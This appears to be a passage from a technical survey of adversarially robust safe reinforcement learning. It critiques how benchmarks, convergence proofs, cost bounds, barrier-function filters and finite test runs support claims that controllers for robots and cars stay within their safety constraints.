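Suppose an agent on the integer line gets a bonus $b$ for every step it spends in an allowed position, and training can choose between policies A and B. Without an adversary, neither policy breaks the constraint, so A earns $3+b$ per step and B earns $2+b$. Training picks A for any value of $b$, so increasing the bonus cannot prepare the agent for an attack that is absent from training.

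With a performance adversary in training, as in RSAC-Rew, the size matters. The adversary minimises the reward including the bonus, so in the long run it can hold A at 2, where A earns $2+b$, or at 4, where A earns 4 and loses the bonus. The worst rewards are

$$\text{A: }\min\{2+b,\;4\}\qquad\text{B: }1+b .$$

Training leads to A if $b$ is below 3 and to B if it is above 3. A tester using $b=1$ would conclude that training against a performance adversary leaves an agent unsafe, but at $b=4$ the same method produces a policy that no permitted push can force over the boundary.

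Li and colleagues' two bonus methods both violated the constraints even without an adversary, which suggests that a larger bonus might have helped. Designers of a fair benchmark would try several bonus sizes, tune them as carefully as their own method's settings, and subtract the bonus before comparing returns.

### Suites that include disturbances

Larger suites involve these choices for many tasks at once, and most of them separate cost from reward less clearly than the experiments on Drone-Run did. *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) tests self-driving programs in dangerous traffic. *Robust Gymnasium* adds disturbances to more than 60 tasks. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) compares attacks and defences for ordinary agents. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compares programs that search for starting conditions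 in which an agent fails.

| Suite | What the attack aims at | Separate attacks on cost and reward? | How it scores the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Crashes | No, safety only | Ten measures, then one weighted total |
| *Robust Gymnasium* | Poor performance | No | Mainly reward, though some tasks have constraints |
| Mohan and colleagues | A higher policy loss | No | Return only, in the published results |
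| Kang and colleagues | Any failure | No | Number of distinct failures |

SafeBench came first and has the most detailed scores. It uses eight typical pre-crash situations from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, such as a car running a red light, each set on ten routes in the CARLA driving simulator. Four search methods produce 2,352 scenarios. One method moves a cyclist's starting position until the car under test hits the cyclist, and another changes the paths of nearby vehicles. These methods are safety adversaries that act through the behaviour of other road users, and none is designed only to delay the car.

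Xu and colleagues measure collisions and three other kinds of violation separately from route completion, travel time and smoothness, but add all ten measures into an overall score. If each measure ran from 0 to 1 with equal weight, a car with a collision score 0.2 worse than its rival's would lose 0.02 overall. It could make that up by scoring 0.07 better on each of acceleration, turning and staying in lane. Since different driving programs led on different measures, the weights partly determine which program ranks first. The travel-time measure counts only completed routes, so a car that crashes on all the slow ones can have a low average time.

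*Robust Gymnasium* covers more channels than the other suites. A tester can disturb the agent's readings, its observed reward, its actions, or physical properties such as wind, gravity and the length of a robot's torso, either at every step or only occasionally. Nine of its tasks have safety constraints, but the general objective is still total reward, and the adversarial mode represents outside forces that degrade performance. One built-in adversary is a large language model that receives a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and returns a false state. It receives no cost signal, so it has little information about how to cause safety violations. However, the software accepts any algorithm as the adversary, so a tester could add one that maximises cost.

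RoAd-RL's attacks change the agent's readings to raise the policy's loss, the number that training tries to lower, rather than directly targeting safety violations or return. One attack takes a single large step, another takes ten smaller steps, and a third alters only the two most influential readings. The software can record safety violations, but the published results include only return, averaged over attack budgets from 0 to 0.05 and divided by the same agent's return without an attack. An agent that kept its full return up to a budget of 0.025 and had zero return at 0.05 would still score about 0.75.

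Dividing by the agent's own return also makes weak agents look more robust than they are. On a spacecraft landing task, an undefended PPO agent scored between 1.28 and 1.47, as though attacks improved it. Mohan and colleagues warn against treating this as robustness, because the agent was barely better than chance and small disturbances sometimes helped it by accident. On a motorway task, another PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 in all 21 combinations of attack and defence, but a policy that ignored its readings would get the same scores. The inactive drone had the same problem. Requiring a minimum absolute reward would flag at least the weak lander.

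The tests also show why a benchmark should score defences when there is no attack. With no defence, a SAC agent on the motorway kept its full return under every attack. Adding a detector that replaces suspicious readings with older ones cut that return to between 15 and 17 per cent. Return alone doesn't show whether the car also crashed more often.

### Failures without an attacker

Kang and colleagues compared fuzzers, a type of program from software testing that tries huge numbers of altered inputs to find the ones that cause failures. Here the input is the starting conditions of an episode, such as the shape of the ground or the positions of other cars, and nothing disturbs the agent afterwards.

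The definition of a "crash" changes from task to task. A two-legged robot crashes if it falls within 300 steps, which is a safety failure. A car in a valley crashes if it hasn't climbed the hill within 200 steps, which is only poor performance. In city traffic, a car crashes if it hits something or fails to arrive in time. A cautious driver who stops whenever he is unsure about a pedestrian could arrive late often enough to have as many crashes as a reckless one.

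Kang and colleagues count a failure only if a second, independently trained policy succeeds from the same start. This excludes starts from which success is impossible, much as the robust invariant set does, but it also excludes failures caused by weaknesses that both policies share. The second driving policy failed in 2.5 per cent of random tests, so some of the discarded starts may have been difficult but possible.

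Which fuzzer looks best depends on whether the search budget is measured in time or in tests. In 12 hours with the walking robot, MDPFuzz found 11,945 distinct crashes and QDFuzz found 7,330. But MDPFuzz ran almost three times as many tests, and only 3.3 per cent of them found crashes, compared with 5.6 per cent for QDFuzz. Random testing came second by total count, ahead of four purpose-built methods. In a simulator where each test takes little compute, running more tests makes up for much of the lack of guidance.

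The repair experiment gives the most useful result for comparing agents. Kang and colleagues retrained the walking robot on the crashes each fuzzer found, then ran all the fuzzers again on each repaired robot. The table shows how the number of crashes changed for three of the repairs. The last column gives the failure rate on 1,000 random starts, which was 1.6 per cent before any repair.

| Source of the crashes for retraining | Same fuzzer | Random testing | MDPFuzz | Failure rate on random starts |
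|---|---|---|---|---|
| QDFuzz | −42% | +15% | +31% | 1.9% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −12% | −18% | −7% | 1.6% |
| MDPFuzz | −20% | −11% | −20% | 1.3% |

When each repair is tested only with the fuzzer that supplied its crashes, QDFuzz's repair easily looks best, even though random testing and MDPFuzz both found more crashes in that robot after the repair than before. SeqDivFuzz's repair looks mediocre against its own fuzzer, but it was the only one of the six that reduced crashes under every fuzzer. On random starts, MDPFuzz's repair tied for first place, though the gap between 1.3 and 1.6 per cent is only three failures in 1,000.

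## What a proof covers and what a passed test shows

Retraining the walking robot on crashes found by QDFuzz made it appear safer when tested with QDFuzz but less safe when tested with two other searches, so passing a test depends on which search is used. A proof can cover every disturbance within a budget, but only for policies that meet its assumptions. Calling a policy safe can mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that a theorem guarantees its safety, that it survived certain attacks, or that it will stay within its limits in use.

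### What DRAC's convergence proof assumes

The convergence theorem of Li and colleagues applies to dual policy iteration, the exact procedure that DRAC approximates. Let $Q_h^k$ be the safety policy's exact safety value after round $k$, $T_h$ one update with the discounted safety equation, and $Q_h^*$ the best possible safety value. The proof shows that

$$Q_h^{k}\le T_h(Q_h^{k})\le Q_h^{k+1}\le Q_h^{*}.$$

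The values never fall and have a ceiling, so they settle. Once they stop changing they solve the safety equation, which has only one solution, so they must equal $Q_h^*$. Each inequality relies on exact calculations, which DRAC replaces with approximations:

| Dual policy iteration | DRAC |
|---|---|
| Finitely many states, actions and disturbances | Continuous ones, handled by neural networks |
| Exact values of each policy before changing it | Small adjustments from batches of recorded steps |
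| A minimum over every disturbance | One disturbance from a trained adversary |
| A ban on inadmissible actions | A penalty with a capped weight |

The theorem also assumes deterministic dynamics, meaning that the state, the action and the disturbance together determine the next state. It covers occasional wheel slip only if the slip counts as a permitted disturbance.

The exact procedure never shrinks the set of states that the task policy can protect. Li and colleagues say this property makes DRAC's training more stable, but it isn't guaranteed for the networks, because an adjustment that raises the safety value in one state can lower it in another.

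Approximation errors can also accumulate. If every update of the safety values is wrong by up to $\delta$, the contraction argument guarantees only that the final values are within

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma_h}$$

of the correct ones. With $\gamma_h=0.99$ and an error of 0.001 per update, that is 0.1, or half the cart's permitted lean. Raising $\gamma_h$ to 0.999 makes this guarantee ten times weaker.

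### A cost bound that allows almost anything

Liu and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from false readings that also applies to neural networks. The policy must meet its cost limit $d$ without an attack, and its action probabilities must not change too quickly with its readings. For any attacker $\nu$ with budget $\epsilon$,

$$J_c(\pi\circ\nu)\le d+2L\epsilon\,c_{\max}\Big(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{4\gamma L\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)\Big(p+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

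$c_{\max}$ is the highest cost of one step, and $p$ is the highest probability, over all states and actions, that the next state is unsafe. $L$ measures how sharply the policy reacts to a change in its reading. If two readings differ by 0.05 and $L=1$, the probability of any group of actions differs by at most 0.05.

Take $L=1$, $\epsilon=0.05$, $c_{\max}=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $p=0.1$. The excess over the limit is then at most

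$$0.1\times(100+1980)\times 99.1\approx 20{,}600 .$$

But with a cost of at most 1 per step, the discounted cost can never exceed 100. The theorem is correct, but with these numbers it rules out nothing. The excess depends on the product $L\epsilon$:

| $L\epsilon$ | Largest excess the bound allows |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20,600 |
| 0.01 | 983 |
| 0.0025 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 28 |
| 0.00023 | 5 |

The bound is informative only when $L\epsilon$ is about 0.0025 or less. At $L=1$, this limits $\epsilon$ to about a twentieth of the attack budget Liu and colleagues used for the car.

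A value of 1 for $L$ is also optimistic. Suppose the cart's policy pushes with a strength of $k\theta$ plus bell-shaped random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

$$L=\frac{k}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

which is about 8 for $k=2$ and $\sigma=0.1$. The budget would have to be about 0.0003 or less for the bound to be informative. Less noise makes $L$ larger, and without noise there is no finite $L$, because even slightly different pushes count as completely different behaviour. An engineer who switches off the policy's randomness after training therefore loses the guarantee altogether.

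Most of the looseness comes from the last factor, where $\gamma/(1-\gamma)=99$ allows for a violation at every step after one wrong action. Liu and colleagues read $p$ as a reason for a safe policy to keep its distance from unsafe states. The advice is sensible, but lowering $p$ from 1 to 0 reduces the factor only from 100 to 99, so a cautious policy barely lowers the bound. They also call the bound tight because the excess is zero when $\epsilon$ or $L$ is zero, but this shows only that it is exact when there is no attack or when the policy ignores its readings.

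Their bound for a single false reading is more useful. With the same numbers, one falsified step can add at most 9.9 to the expected cost, which is well below 100 but almost twice the cost limit of 5 in their experiments.

### The joint Bellman operator

Rao and colleagues allow random dynamics in their proof and merge reward and safety into a single value. For a state $x$, an action $u$ and a disturbance $a$, their joint value satisfies

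$$Q(x,u,a)=(1-\gamma)\min\{r,\,Kh(x)\}+\gamma\min\big\{r+\mathbb{E}[V(x')],\;K\,Q_h^{\pi}(x,u,a)\big\}.$$

$V(x')$ is the best joint value the agent can get from the next state against the worst disturbance, $Q_h^\pi$ is the safety value of the agent's current policy, and $K$ is a scale factor. The joint Bellman operator replaces the left side with the right side.

Rewards in this formulation are never negative. If $K$ is large enough and the safety value is clearly negative for every unsafe action, unsafe actions get a negative joint value, while safe ones get at least zero. The agent then prefers a safe action however much reward an unsafe one would earn. A large $K$ also keeps the safety cap above any return a safe policy could earn, so the cap doesn't affect the choice among safe actions.

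The calculation is circular because the safety value depends on the policy, which depends on the joint value, which in turn depends on the safety value. A tiny change in the joint value can switch the policy to another action and make the safety value jump. Rao and colleagues therefore make the safety value learn much faster than the joint value, so that it always nearly matches the current policy. Under their conditions, the final policy keeps the system in the robust invariant set against every disturbance sequence and has the highest worst-case return of any safe policy.

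Those conditions are demanding. The states, actions and disturbances must again be finite in number, and learning must settle close to joint values that already produce a safe policy. The proof shows that learning then moves to such values and stays there, but it doesn't show that learning from a random start gets that close. The proof also doesn't cover violations during training.

The proof also assumes that, for every unsafe action, some disturbance makes the safety value clearly negative. This excludes some cases with random transitions, because the safety equation averages over next states. Suppose an action leads to a safety value of 0.2 nine times in ten and −0.5 the tenth time. The average is 0.13, so the action looks safe although it leaves the robust invariant set one time in ten.

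The last condition is the size of $K$. It must be at least

$$K^*=\frac{(2-\gamma)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest reward per step and $\delta$ is the lowest safety value that any safe policy has inside the robust invariant set. On the integer line, position 3 belongs to the set and has $h(3)=0$, so $\delta=0$ and no finite $K$ is large enough. Defining $h$ as $3.5-x$ allows the same integers but raises $\delta$ to 0.5, so at $\gamma=0.99$, $K$ must be 202 times the highest reward. A robot with continuous states normally has the first problem, because the safety value is zero at the edge of the set. For $\delta=0$, Rao and colleagues have a weaker theorem, in which the lost return shrinks to zero as $K$ grows, under further conditions.

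The test of the exact calculation used an object that moves along a line, with 60,379 states and nine possible accelerations. The object must stay within 1 of the centre, but the reward favours moving towards 1.2. Every method in the table avoided violations, and the numbers are the average return lost compared with the best safe policy.

| Method | Average loss of return |
|---|---|
| Joint value, $K=20{,}000$ | 0 |
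| Ordinary reward values, choosing only among safe actions | 0.301 |
| Safety filter that intervenes at the last moment | 0.452 |
| Joint value, $K=10{,}000$ | 0.541 |
| Joint value, $K=1{,}000$ | 5.615 |

The joint value was optimal at the largest $K$, but at half that $K$ it did worse than two simpler methods. This test had no disturbance, so it checked the combination of reward and safety but not robustness.

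JointSAC, the neural version, uses values of $K$ between 200 and 1,200. The units differ between tasks, but with rewards of up to 1 per step, 1,200 is large enough under the formula only if $\delta$ is at least 0.084. For each task, Rao and colleagues chose the largest value that caused neither violations nor unstable training. On Walker2D, raising $K$ too far made training unstable. JointSAC's safety estimate also learns only twice as fast as its joint value, whereas the proof requires the ratio of their speeds to grow without limit.

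### What 250 clean episodes show

When the theorem doesn't cover the trained network, the evidence has to come from tests. Suppose a tester runs 250 independent episodes, as many as Liu and colleagues ran per attack, and sees no violation. If each episode has a probability $q$ of a violation, the chance of this result is $(1-q)^{250}$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $q$ that makes this chance 5 per cent:

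$$q=1-0.05^{1/250}\approx 0.012 .$$

A policy that breaks its constraint in 1.2 per cent of episodes would therefore pass the test one time in 20. A robot that failed at that rate and ran 100 times a day would average more than one failure a day.

| Episodes without a violation | 95% upper bound per episode |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Liu and colleagues split their 250 episodes evenly among five training runs, so the pooled result estimates only the average failure rate of the five policies. A buyer gets one policy, and 50 episodes without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 5.8 per cent for that policy.

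Five runs provide even less evidence about the next one. If all five produced safe policies, the same calculation with $n=5$ gives an upper bound of 45 per cent on the probability that another run produces an unsafe policy.

These bounds apply only to the adversary used in the test. Policy A on the integer line, for example, would pass a million episodes against the performance adversary and still be unsafe. More episodes reduce the uncertainty about that adversary, but evaluating the policy against a stronger one requires a new test.

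### JointSAC's eleven tasks

Rao and colleagues tested JointSAC on an inverted pendulum, a hopper, a walker and eight tasks with speed limits. The adversary pushes the robot's torso to make it fall or, in the speed-limit tasks, exceed the limit. Each violating step adds 1 to the cost. PCPO, one of the comparison methods, first improves the reward and then moves the policy back towards the constraint. PCPO and the two Lagrangian methods had a cost limit of zero.

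| Method | Tasks with a reported cost of 0.00 | Highest average cost on any task |
|---|---|---|
| JointSAC | 7 | 0.03 |
| Safety filter | 7 | 0.35 |
| SAC-Lag | 2 | 17.06 |
| PCPO | 2 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lag | 0 | 152.87 |

JointSAC also earned more reward than the safety filter on every task except the pendulum, where the two were practically equal. Combining safety with high reward on this many tasks is an advance. However, the safety filter was safer on two hopper tasks, where it had a lower cost than JointSAC.

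Rao and colleagues describe JointSAC's violations as "near-zero", which is accurate but a weaker claim than zero. Each reported cost is an average over 1,500 episodes, rounded to two decimals, so even a cost of 0.00 could include up to seven violations.

The spread of the costs is more worrying than the average. The standard deviation of five non-negative numbers is at most $\sqrt5$, or about 2.24, times their mean, and equals that only if four of them are zero. PPO-Lag's highest average cost is 152.87 with a standard deviation of 341.14, which is 2.23 times the mean, so one of the five training runs caused nearly all of the cost.

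JointSAC's highest cost follows the same pattern. Allowing for rounding, its reported values of 0.03 and 0.08 are possible only if one run had an average cost of about 0.17 and the other four had almost none. If a failed episode has a cost of 1, the policy from that run failed in about one episode in six, and the average of 0.03 would be of little use to anyone who deployed it.

Rao and colleagues chose the five seeds because algorithms in Safety-Gymnasium had reportedly been stable on them, so the seeds were not a random sample. They also chose the strength of the pushes by hand, and any stronger push caused many violations for every method. The results therefore describe performance just below the point where JointSAC starts to fail.

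The adversaries may also have favoured JointSAC. Each comparison method for constrained problems trained against an adversary that minimised that method's own objective. For the two Lagrangian methods, this objective was a weighted mix of reward and cost, so the adversary could miss the same attacks as any other combined adversary. Rao and colleagues don't specify whether every method faced the same adversary in the final tests.

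An independent attacker could settle much of this by training a new safety adversary against each frozen policy. JointSAC has 55 policies on these tasks, and training each took up to four days on one graphics processor. If each attack took as long, testing them all would take at most 220 processor-days.

### Robust control barrier functions

Oh and colleagues correct a task policy's actions with a filter based on a robust control barrier function. This function gives each state a number that is non-negative in a protected set. From every state in the set, some action must keep that number from falling too far in one step, whatever the disturbance. They prove that the exact safety value $V_h^*$ is such a function and that it protects the whole robust invariant set, while many earlier methods protect only part of it.

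The filter picks the action closest to the task policy's choice that satisfies

$$\min_{a}Q_h^*(x,u,a)\ge\beta\big(V_h^*(x)\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets how far the safety value may fall. If $\beta(v)=0.9v$ and the present safety value is 0.1, the filter accepts an action only if its worst-case safety value is at least 0.09. A filter that waits until the last moment would accept anything down to 0.

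That difference matters when the safety value is only an estimate. Suppose the estimate is 0.03 too high. The last-moment filter may then accept an action whose true value is −0.03, while the gradual filter's estimate of 0.09 corresponds to a true value of 0.06, which is still safe. But a task policy that keeps pushing towards the boundary can use up this margin. After 12 steps that each reduce the estimate by 10 per cent, the estimate has fallen from 0.1 to 0.028, which is less than the 0.03 error.

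For a robot with a high-dimensional state, Oh and colleagues learn the safety value by training a controller against an adversary. They then train another disturbance network against many controllers, saved at different stages of several training runs. This network takes both the state and the controller's action as input, so unlike DRAC's safety adversary, it can respond to an unusual action. The filter uses this network's disturbance instead of minimizing over all disturbances.

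The guarantee for the neural version is narrow. If no small change to the disturbance network's parameters would make it more dangerous, an action that passes the filter's check also passes against networks with nearly the same parameters. The guarantee may not cover a very different disturbance, such as a push from the other side. The check also relies on the learned safety value, which may be wrong.

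In the four-legged robot test, the adversary could push anywhere on the torso with a force of up to 50 newtons, and a trial counted as a failure if a corner of the torso came within 10 centimetres of the ground. The filter's perfect record there has a related weakness. The adversary used the same disturbance network that the filter runs before choosing an action, so the filter could predict the push exactly. Even against this one adversary, fifty trials without a failure leave an upper bound of 5.8 per cent on the failure rate.

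The pendulum test is more convincing. Its state has only two dimensions, so Oh and colleagues could calculate the robust invariant set on a grid, and the learned set nearly matched it. They also froze each filter's actions and computed the most harmful disturbance against it. None of the learned filter's 20 trajectories failed.

Two older barrier functions also passed, each on 20 trajectories that started near the edge of its own protected set. One was not a valid barrier function for this pendulum because its design assumed unlimited control force. A filter can therefore pass a strong test without a valid proof.

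### Certification, model error and hardware

Oh and colleagues suggest two ways to check a neural filter after training. One is conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to choose a margin that covers a set share of new cases. The coverage holds only if the new cases resemble the held-out ones, and an adversary can choose cases that don't. Coverage of single steps is also a much weaker guarantee than coverage of whole runs. If 99 per cent of steps are covered and errors are independent, only 37 per cent of 100-step runs are covered at every step.

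Before each action, the other check simulates the next few seconds with an adversary pushing the simulated robot. This can catch mistakes in the learned safety value, but the result depends on the simulator and on the disturbances the adversary tries.

The simulator itself may be wrong, for example about the cart's mass or the friction on the track. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning Without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this kind of error by requiring the agent to satisfy its constraints under the worst model in a set of possible models. Strong duality can fail in such problems, so the paper's algorithm, RRPO, works directly on the constrained problem without a Lagrangian weight.

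Ma and colleagues prove that, under mild technical assumptions, RRPO reaches an approximately optimal policy that satisfies the constraints. Its speed matches the best known theoretical limit if the models in its set of possible models don't differ too much. They tested it in a grid world, where a method that ignored model error could break the constraints under the worst model. The guarantee covers errors in the simulator's mass or friction only if the set contains the true model, and nobody can prove that it does using the simulator alone.

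The set of disturbances can also be too broad. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, describe a simulated car whose steering sometimes reverses. Turning right near an obstacle is dangerous because the car may turn left into it, while driving straight past is safe. If the set also includes impossible disturbances, such as a sudden turn while the wheel is straight, even driving straight looks dangerous.

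One method learns a model of the robot's surroundings from camera images and uses conformal prediction to limit the disturbances to plausible ones. A filter then looks for actions that remain safe under the worst of these disturbances. On a real Franka robot arm, the filter cut the failure rate from 44 to 13 per cent.

Hardware tests like this include friction, sensor faults and delays that nobody thought to simulate. But they are a poor way to find the worst disturbance, because the tester can't freely choose the amount of oil on a spatula at every moment. They are also slow: showing with 95 per cent confidence that an arm fails less than once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure. At one minute per attempt, that is about three weeks of non-stop testing.
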